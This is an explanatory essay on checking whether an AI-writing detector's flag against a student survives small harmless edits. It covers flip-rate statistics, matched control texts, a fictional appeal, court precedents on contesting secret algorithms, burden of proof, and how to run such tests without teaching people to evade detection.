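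The size of the edits matters too. Park and colleagues found that detectors' scores tended to shift more when the editor had changed more of the document. For the detector BiScope, whose scores mostly fell after editing, the correlation between the amount of editing and the change in score was −0.42. A protocol could limit the edits in each copy to, say, 3% of the characters, counting both deletions and additions. Counting changed word positions can overstate the size of an edit, because deleting one "the" moves every later word. In Shill and Nandi's experiment, deleting articles changed 82% of the average text by that measure.

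Formatting has little effect on some classifiers' verdicts. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial web content, tested its classifier on posts with the formatting codes removed and with titles added or removed. The classifier still detected at least 247 of 250 AI posts, and it mislabeled 15 or 18 of 235 human posts as AI, depending on the format.

Cleaning a file can also change its verdict. Shill and Nandi tried replacing look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, with ordinary letters. A table of 47 replacements worked without raising false flags on untouched human texts. A much larger Unicode list altered 15% of the untouched documents in one collection and raised false flags for four of the nine detectors. The tester should therefore run the detector on both the original and the cleaned file.

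Removing quotations and testing excerpts are bigger changes, and the tester should report their results separately. Quotations are other people's words, so if removing them makes a flag disappear, the flag may have had little to do with the student's own prose. A 1,200-word essay yields seven overlapping 600-word excerpts if a new excerpt starts every 100 words. If only the excerpts containing the conclusion are flagged, the panel knows which part to ask about. The verdicts may differ because a chatbot wrote just that part, so the difference isn't necessarily an error.

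### Running the same test on texts of known origin

Suppose half of the synonym edits remove a student's flag. To interpret this, the panel needs to know how often the same edits remove flags from AI texts. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of AI texts that Binoculars flagged fell from 74% to 30%. More than half of the flagged AI texts therefore lost their flags, so a student who had used a chatbot could easily get the same result.

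The tester should therefore repeat the whole procedure on human and AI texts that resemble the disputed essay. Abebe and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for forensic software. Length is an obvious feature to match, since a classifier may seem accurate only because the AI texts in a test are longer. *SlopShape* checked for this by matching human and AI posts on length, and its detection score fell only from 97.0 to 96.9.

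For the human texts, a school could use supervised essays or work from before ChatGPT. For the AI texts, it could have several chatbots answer the same assignment. The tester must keep the threshold the school used, because choosing a new one for each type of edit could hide extra false flags that the edits caused.

She also has to check that the labels are right. Shill and Nandi found that in one published test set, 336 of the 1,008 texts labeled human contained machine text. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On that set it would flag about 269 of the mislabeled texts and 7 of the others, so its false positive rate would appear to be 27%.

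### How many edits are enough

Suppose a share p of all permitted edits would flip the verdict, and the tester draws n of them independently at random. The probability that none of them flips it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Edited copies, with no flips | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
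| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A tester who wants to show that the flip rate is below 5% needs to test at least 59 copies and see no flips. Ten copies without a flip are weak evidence of stability, because the true rate could still be one in four.

Suppose 6 of 60 copies flip. The estimated flip rate is 10%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 20.5%, so the true rate could plausibly be twice the estimate. The chance of six or more flips would be 2.5% if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the chance of six or fewer would be 2.5% if it were at the upper limit.

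The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], gives a narrower interval of 2.4% to 17.6%. It fails when there are no flips, because it then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few copies the tester ran. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this kind of interval in simulations. With 100 data points, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Exact intervals are often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which here runs from 4.7% to 20.1%. The exact and Wilson intervals would rarely lead a panel to different conclusions, but the tester should choose the method in advance.

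Some copies may get no result, perhaps because the detector can't read the file. Rhea and colleagues warn that leaving out failed inputs may have biased their results. If 3 of 50 scored copies flip and another 10 fail, the flip rate is 6% among the scored copies. For all 60, the rate could be between 5% and 22%.

The report should also give the scores. If the threshold is 0.80 and no copy's verdict flips, a lowest score of 0.95 is more reassuring than one of 0.81. But even a large margin doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. Crystal scored two people's "steadiness" at around 30 from a plain-text résumé and around 60 from a PDF.

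### Why the choice of edits matters

The formulas for these intervals assume independent trials, but different edits to the same essay can flip a verdict for the same reason. Suppose a flag depends mostly on the opening paragraph. Ten copies that each replace the same unusual word there provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, fifty-nine reruns of a deterministic detector give identical results and count as a single trial, so the 4.95% limit does not apply.

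In tests of language models, several questions may concern the same passage. Miller shows that allowing for the connections between such questions made the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, about three times as large on one reading test.

Suppose the 60 copies are edited essays, 15 each with changes to spelling, punctuation, formatting and synonyms, and all six flips are among the synonym copies. The ordinary standard error is 3.9 percentage points. Miller's formula, which treats each type of edit as a group of related trials, raises it to 8.7 points. This figure is still rough, because four groups are very few, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals adjusted this way are also unreliable for small samples.

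Reporting each group separately is clearer. Six of the 15 synonym copies flipped, with an exact interval of 16% to 68%, and none of the other 45 did. Looking at several groups makes a misleading result more likely, so the tester should correct for this, as Rhea and colleagues did for their many statistical tests. The stricter of their two corrections divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 1.25% for each of four groups.

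Random selection solves part of the problem. A program could generate thousands of permitted copies, and the tester could draw some at random. The draws are then independent, and the interval correctly describes the share of copies in that pool whose verdict would flip, though not the share among all the harmless edits someone might make.

A flip rate means little without the list of edits that produced it, because the mix of edits can change the overall rate even if the essay and the detector stay the same. In the example, 40% of synonym copies flip and no others do, for an overall rate of 10%. If the tester had instead used 45 synonym copies and 15 copies of the other types combined, she would have expected 18 flips, or 30%.

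This gives both sides a chance to cheat. A student could keep trying synonyms until one removed the flag. A university could fill the test with font changes that the detector discards before scoring, then report that the verdict didn't change for any of the 60 copies. Either side could also stop the test as soon as the results favored it.

To prevent this, both sides should agree in advance on the pool of edits, the number of copies of each type, and the flip rate at which the flag would count as fragile. A program can then choose the copies with a random seed that neither side picked. Either side could still experiment with the detector first to look for weaknesses worth testing, but the panel would rely on a new set of copies drawn at random, not on those early results.

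### A fictional appeal

Nadia's 1,200-word history essay scores 0.86 on a deterministic detector with a threshold of 0.80, and her professor reports her with no other evidence. When she appeals, the university still has the original report, and the vendor can still run the version of the detector that produced it.

A program makes copies of her essay, each with changes to its spelling, punctuation or formatting, or with some words replaced by synonyms. Two readers reject a few in which a synonym has changed the meaning, and the program replaces them until there are 15 copies of each type. The two sides agree to call the flag fragile if at least 12 of the 60 copies (20%) are not flagged. If the original version of the classifier does not flag her essay again, they will call the result not reproducible.

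The university has already run the same procedure on 300 human essays and 300 AI essays of similar length and subject. The procedure produced stable flags on 210 of the AI essays and 2 of the human ones, and fragile flags on 30 AI essays and 12 human ones. Stable flags were therefore 105 times as common among AI essays as among human ones, while fragile flags were 2.5 times as common. The ratio for stable flags is very uncertain because only two human essays received them. The exact interval for the human rate runs from 0.08% to 2.4%, so the ratio could be as low as 29 or higher than 800.

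The university ran the original and 60 edited copies of each of the 600 control essays, for a total of 36,600 runs. Doing this for a single appeal would make no sense, but the results can be reused in other appeals that involve the same classifier version and similar essays.

Nadia's test could have one of these results:

| Result | What the tester finds | What the panel does |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Three reruns score 0.86, and all 60 copies keep the flag, with a lowest score of 0.82 | Keeps the flag as evidence and considers Nadia's own evidence |
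| Fragile | Three reruns score 0.86, but 24 of the 60 copies lose the flag | Closes the case unless there is independent evidence of misconduct |
| Not reproducible | Three reruns of the essay she submitted score 0.31 | Withdraws the flag and corrects her record |

If the flag is stable, the upper limit on the flip rate is 4.9%. Nadia could still be innocent, because two human-written essays in the control group also had stable flags. The panel should look at her drafts and ask her about the essay.

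If 24 copies lose the flag, the flip rate is 40%, with an exact interval of 28% to 53%. The whole interval lies above the agreed 20%, so the result is clearly fragile. The professor could still bring a case if he found several invented references, but the flag would add little to that case.

With six flips, the flag would count as stable under the agreed rule, but the interval would reach 20.5%, so the tester couldn't rule out a flip rate above the cut-off. The panel should then be cautious about using the control group's figure for stable flags.

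If the original version gives Nadia's essay 0.31, the professor may have uploaded the wrong file. The panel doesn't need to prove this before withdrawing the flag, just as a positive drug test is cancelled if a laboratory fails to confirm it. The university should also check the other essays he uploaded that day, because another student may have received Nadia's score. If the other tests find no mistake and he still suspects her, he can ask her to explain her work, but he needs new evidence to accuse her.

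### Evidence an appeal body could request

Most appeals would not need a full stability test. An appeal body could instead work through this list, ordered roughly from least to most effort, and stop once it has enough evidence to decide the case. The times are rough estimates.

1. The detector's full report, including the score, threshold, version, settings and time. (Minutes, if the school saved them.)
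2. Confirmation that the detector analyzed the right file and that the text was long enough. (Minutes.)
3. The course's rules on AI help and the vendor's definition of AI-written text. (Minutes.)
4. One rerun of the original file and one of a cleaned copy. (Minutes.)
5. The student's drafts, notes, sources and version history. (An hour or two to read.)
6. A conversation with the student about the essay. (An hour or two, with preparation.)
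7. A short piece of supervised writing on a similar subject. (Half a day.)
8. A test with 60 edited copies and two blind readers. (A day or two.)
9. The same test on matched human and AI texts. (Weeks, unless the results already exist.)

The four checks that take minutes are a reasonable minimum for any appeal that involves a detector. The edited copies and matched texts are worth the effort when the flag is central to the case and the penalty is serious.

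Drafts and conversations rank above the edited copies because they take less effort and concern the student rather than the detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that an instructor can choose each question based on the previous answer. He could ask why the student picked a particular example, where a quotation came from, or how her argument would change under a new assumption. None of these methods is infallible. For instance, time pressure can affect an oral examination, and people can manipulate some records.

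### When the test is uninformative

A stability test can't help if the school and the detector's developer define "AI-written" differently. If the developer counts grammar-corrected texts as AI, the detector could flag a student on every run and be correct by the developer's definition, even though she followed the school's rules. Schnell mentions another debatable case, a writer who accepts a chatbot's outline but writes every sentence herself.

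Mixed authorship causes a related problem. Suppose a student writes a draft, a chatbot rewrites parts of it, and she revises the result. A flip in the verdict could mean that the detector is unreliable, or that the text lies near the boundary between the detector's categories. The panel would learn more by asking which parts the chatbot rewrote and whether the course allowed it.

The test is also of little use if the original version of the classifier is no longer available, because the tester can then measure only how stable the current version's verdict is. It is less informative for very short texts, where even small edits can change a large share of the words. It doesn't apply if a student admits that a chatbot wrote the essay and disputes only the penalty.

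Sometimes the finished text doesn't contain enough information to identify its author, however good the detector is. Suppose an exam answer can take only three forms. Students write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and chatbots produce them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The best strategy is to guess the likelier author for each form. If half the answers come from chatbots, even this strategy will be wrong 30% of the time. Schnell gives the general formula for the smallest possible average error when human and AI texts are equally common:

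smallest error = ½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the smallest possible error is ½(1 − 0.4) = 30%. Editing the answer and rerunning the detector cannot reduce this error, because every edited copy comes from the same text. A conversation or a supervised answer might reduce it, because the panel would have something new to compare with the original.

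## Who can run the test, who pays and who must prove what

Nadia's fictional appeal went smoothly because the vendor could still run the old version of its detector and the university had already tested 600 control essays. A real student may find that nobody will run the version that flagged her.

### What students, universities and vendors can do

A student can't pay to run Turnitin's detector herself, because it works only for accounts under an institution's license, according to Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?*. She can see her score only if her instructor shares the report with her, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*. Dagens PS reports that Orion Newby told The Times he kept asking Adelphi for the evidence and it refused to show him.

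The university can do more because it holds the report and can resubmit the essay. According to Mount Marty University's *Turnitin Product Release Notes*, investigators with the right license have been able to see the AI scores for all of a student's submissions in one place since January 2026. They can look for a pattern across these scores, which the student has never seen.

When an essay is resubmitted after an update, Turnitin scores it with the new model rather than the old one and leaves the original report unchanged, as its *AI writing detection model* explains. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warns that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it may therefore get different scores.

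The vendor may have kept the old model, but customers have to rely on its account of what changed. In *NEW AI in Turnitin*, a thread on Turnitin's user forum, someone reported that AI percentages had soared after an update on July 15. A Turnitin employee replied that the update had not changed the detection model. The employee may well be right, since a different set of assignments could also raise the percentages, but nobody could check without access to both versions.

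GPTZero released 15 models in 2025, about one every 24 days, according to Adam and Cui's *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*. At that rate, if a student learned of an allegation four months after submitting her essay, GPTZero would have released about five new models in the meantime. Adam and Cui, who write for the company, criticize researchers for publishing results without naming the version they tested.

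Contracts can also restrict testing. Adam and Cui complain that Turnitin gives access only to educators, and that Copyleaks blocked GPTZero's account because the tests broke its terms of service. Copyleaks may only have wanted to keep out a competitor, but a term that broad could also stop a student's expert. DeepAIDetector, an obscure vendor, forbids users to probe its service without an agreement. The clause seems aimed at security testing, but a vendor could argue that it covers submitting 60 edited copies of one essay. GPTZero, by contrast, offers researchers free access.

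Universities have more bargaining power with vendors than students do. A university could refuse to sign a license unless the vendor agrees to keep each version of the classifier until the deadline for appeals has passed and to allow testing in those appeals.

### The Houston teachers

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a challenge by teachers who couldn't check the scores used against them. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program that estimates how much a teacher adds to her students' test results. According to the court, SAS, the company that owns the program, compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the resulting score by its standard error. A result below −2 put her in the lowest of five categories.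 A teacher at −2.01 was therefore rated "well below" average and one at −1.99 only "below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

SAS kept the method secret from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that no teacher could reproduce her own from the information she received. The teachers' expert had more access but could not reproduce the scores either. The district also would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the scores for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' results.

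The district argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. Judge Stephen Smith rejected this, partly because the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. He relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest their urine because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court in that case held that due process required giving the controllers a chance to run their own tests, and Smith held that the teachers needed the same chance.

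A student faces a similar problem if the vendor has deleted the version of the classifier that flagged her. Unlike the controllers, who had lost the sample, she still has her essay, but nobody can run it through that version again.

Smith let the due process claim go to trial but did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if a secret algorithm denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) says the teachers successfully argued that the district breached their rights, but the case settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to fire teachers over these scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

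A student at a public university could cite the ruling to support a request to rerun her essay on the original version of the detector. The ruling gives less support for testing 60 edited copies, because Smith used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method. A detector can meet that standard and still change its verdict when someone corrects a typo. The teachers also argued that the scores were volatile and depended on the choice of model. Smith dismissed that claim because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

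### Source code in State v. Pickett

Prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case said that the DNA program TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for its source code before cross-examining its designer, Mark Perlin, at a hearing on the program's reliability. The trial judge refused, but in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision. It told the judge to order disclosure of the code and of records of tests, bugs and changes, under a protective order that would keep them confidential.

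Prosecutors had already offered a restricted inspection, in which the defense expert could look at the 170,000 lines of code under supervision and take only handwritten notes. The defense would automatically have owed $1 million if anyone mishandled the material, even through negligence. Perlin estimated that reading the code this way would take more than eight years. The appeals court noted that a model order for patent cases in California, where the commercial stakes can be enormous, has no such penalty.

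Defendants don't get this access automatically. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett's expert submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why. A student without an expert would find it hard to make a comparable request.

People in the field disagree about whether reading code is a good way to find errors. The court pointed to mistakes in two similar programs. STRmix (2021), which makes one of them, replied that laboratory analysts had discovered its error while using the program and that the corrections were minor. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing is what reveals such errors. The court had acknowledged that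 testing first exposed the STRmix error, but it considered code review crucial in finding faults in a program from New York.

A student would learn more from a trained detector's change log and bug reports than from its code, which reveals little. Pickett's expert wanted to run TrueAllele as well as read its code, and a student's expert would most need to run the detector.

### Who should have to prove that a flag is stable

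Even with full access, someone has to decide who must show that a flag is stable or unstable. If the student must show instability, testing happens only when someone thinks it will matter, and she has the strongest motive to look for a fault. But she also has the least access to the detector, and a panel might refuse to look at new results, as the panel in Yang's case refused new ChatGPT outputs.

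The rules could instead require a university to show that a flag is stable before relying on it. The university chose the detector, holds the license and can reuse one set of control results in many appeals. This requirement would also stop institutions from threatening people's jobs over scores they have never checked, as Houston did. The main weakness is that a panel may treat a stable flag as proof, although innocent students can have stable flags too.

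The vendor could also certify each version in advance, so that one test serves every customer. Before each update, Turnitin already runs its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT to check that the false positive rate is below 1%. It could make small edits to the same papers and publish how often its verdicts change. But an outside body would need to check the result for each version, which would have meant 15 checks for GPTZero in 2025. The published rate would also be an average, so it wouldn't show whether a particular student's flag would change after small edits.

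Suppose 200 cases a year depend on a flag, and 40 of those flags are fragile. Suppose also that a stability test takes a day and a half and always identifies a fragile flag. If students have to show instability, suppose a quarter of them manage to get a test.

| Rule | Tests of individual flags | Fragile flags found | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student must show instability | 50 | 10 | 75 days |
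| University must show stability | 200 | 40 | 300 days |
| Vendor certifies in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 days |

The vendor's certificate might correctly report that 20% of flags are fragile, but nobody would know which 40. Three hundred days is a lot of work, but the university could avoid most of it by bringing fewer cases that depend on a flag, which is a good reason to give it the burden.

A compromise could follow the American rules on workplace drug tests. A truck driver only has to ask for the second test, and the first result doesn't count if the second bottle of the sample is missing. Similarly, a student could ask for a stability test without offering any evidence, and the university would have to produce a stable result or withdraw the flag. If three quarters of flagged students asked, the university would run 150 tests and find 30 of the 40 fragile flags.

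### Proving that you did not use AI

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Misconduct rules normally place it on the university, so asking a student to prove that she didn't use AI reverses it. Suppose 20 flagged students have no drafts, ten of them used AI, and the panel can't tell which ten. Under the usual rule, the panel clears all 20, including the ten who cheated. If the students have to prove their innocence, it punishes all 20, half of them wrongly.

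The reversed burden of proof is especially hard to meet because not using a chatbot leaves no record. An honest student can only offer evidence of her own work, such as notes and drafts.

A university with good evidence can still expect the student to respond to it. If three references in her essay don't exist, it is reasonable to ask where she found them and to hold a poor answer against her. It is unfair to do the same when the only evidence is a classifier's flag of unknown reliability. Requiring her to prove that the flag is unstable is similarly unfair, because she has to discredit the evidence before the university has shown that it deserves any weight.

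### What appeals cost and who brings them

Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. The sanction was a plagiarism workshop, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion.

Running a detector costs far less. GPTZero subscriptions cost $15 to $24 a month according to Sacra's investment research page *Bundling risks commoditizing GPTZero*, though these prices may be out of date. API Evangelist, a directory of software services, lists a limit of 30,000 automated requests an hour. At that speed, 60 edited copies would take about seven seconds, and the 36,600 runs behind Nadia's control results would take about 73 minutes. A word limit could raise the price, since 60 copies of a 1,200-word essay contain 72,000 words.

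Most of the expense is staff time. At $40 an hour, 12 hours of preparing and checking the copies would cost $480. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for more than 200 tests, not counting the control essays. But a stability test would not have replaced the Newbys' lawsuit, because much of the ruling concerned how Adelphi had handled the case.

People with money or an organization behind them are more likely to pursue a challenge to the end. Newby's family paid for a lawyer and had also used tutors at home and a university support program that costs $5,000 a semester. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members. Even so, the union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had sought to end over low scores, and all 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through the termination process.

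According to Pursuit, some submitters in the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied also said the process should be clear and accessible because people differ in their ability to contest a decision. Many wanted a human to review disputed decisions, which could be more work than staff can handle. The submissions were opinions about a government proposal rather than accounts from people who had appealed, so they don't show how many people give up or why.

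If students have to request a stability test, some who need it won't ask. A university that wants to expel someone mainly because of a flag should therefore run the test automatically and pay for it.

### Testing without helping people evade detection

Anyone who can submit altered texts and see the verdicts learns a little each time about what the detector reacts to. With enough attempts, a student could learn to disguise AI writing, and a company could build a product from that knowledge. This risk is the best reason for vendors to restrict what-if access. Adam and Cui call the worry understandable, but they want detectors to be open to good-faith testing.

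Secrecy offers limited protection when people can already buy software that disguises AI text. Adam and Cui tested 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing and by more than 12 such services. By their count, GPTZero caught 92% of the texts and Pangram 3.2 caught 68%. A test run after submission also can't help a student disguise the essay she has handed in, though it might help with her next one.

A neutral body could reduce that risk by running the test itself and choosing the edited copies at random, so that students couldn't use it to try out their own edits. Limiting each student's queries would not be enough, because 200 appeals a year with 60 copies each would produce 12,000 queries, and students could pool what they learned. The body would therefore put the copies and their scores in a sealed report and tell the student only the flip rate and its interval.

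But the panel also needs the flip rate for each type of edit, which would help someone evade the detector. An expert acting for the student could read the full report under a protective order like the one in Pickett's case. The EU's highest court similarly lets a judge or regulator inspect trade secrets. If the student can't afford an expert, the body should provide one.

Sealing makes it harder for a student to answer the evidence against her, so it should cover only details that would help people evade detection. She should always see the original report, the score and the classifier's version.

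The same body could keep a working copy of each version until the deadline for appeals has passed. It should not earn anything from selling detectors or from finding students responsible. Margot Kaminski, a law professor quoted by Pursuit, similarly questions whether a company can give its users a fair process when its interests differ from theirs. Universities could fund the body with a fee on each detector license, so that students don't have to pay and vendors don't choose their own testers.

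### Dropping the score as evidence

A university could avoid the stability test and most of these arrangements by excluding detector scores from hearings and relying on drafts or oral questioning. Questioning a student takes an hour or two, about an eighth as long as the test, and a panel would want to talk to her even after a stable result.

Software can make evidence of drafting easier to collect. Turnitin Clarity, a program in which students write their assignments, shows instructors pasted text, typing patterns, writing time and earlier drafts, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025). Students must accept being watched as they write, and the program can't help with an essay written elsewhere. Newsday reports that some professors have students write by hand in class instead. It also describes oral exams in which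 an AI tool assesses the answers, but these would give students another automated verdict to contest.

Excluding scores would let some students who cheated go unpunished, because a flag may be the only sign of AI use in a polished essay. A university could still use scores privately to decide whom to question, but an unstable detector would then influence who faces an investigation.

Judgments from oral questioning can be unstable too, since one examiner may find a hesitant answer suspicious while another puts it down to nerves. A university could check this by recording interviews, with the students' consent, and asking a second examiner to judge each one without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. If the examiners often disagreed, a finding based only on an interview would be open to the same objection as one based on an unstable classifier flag.
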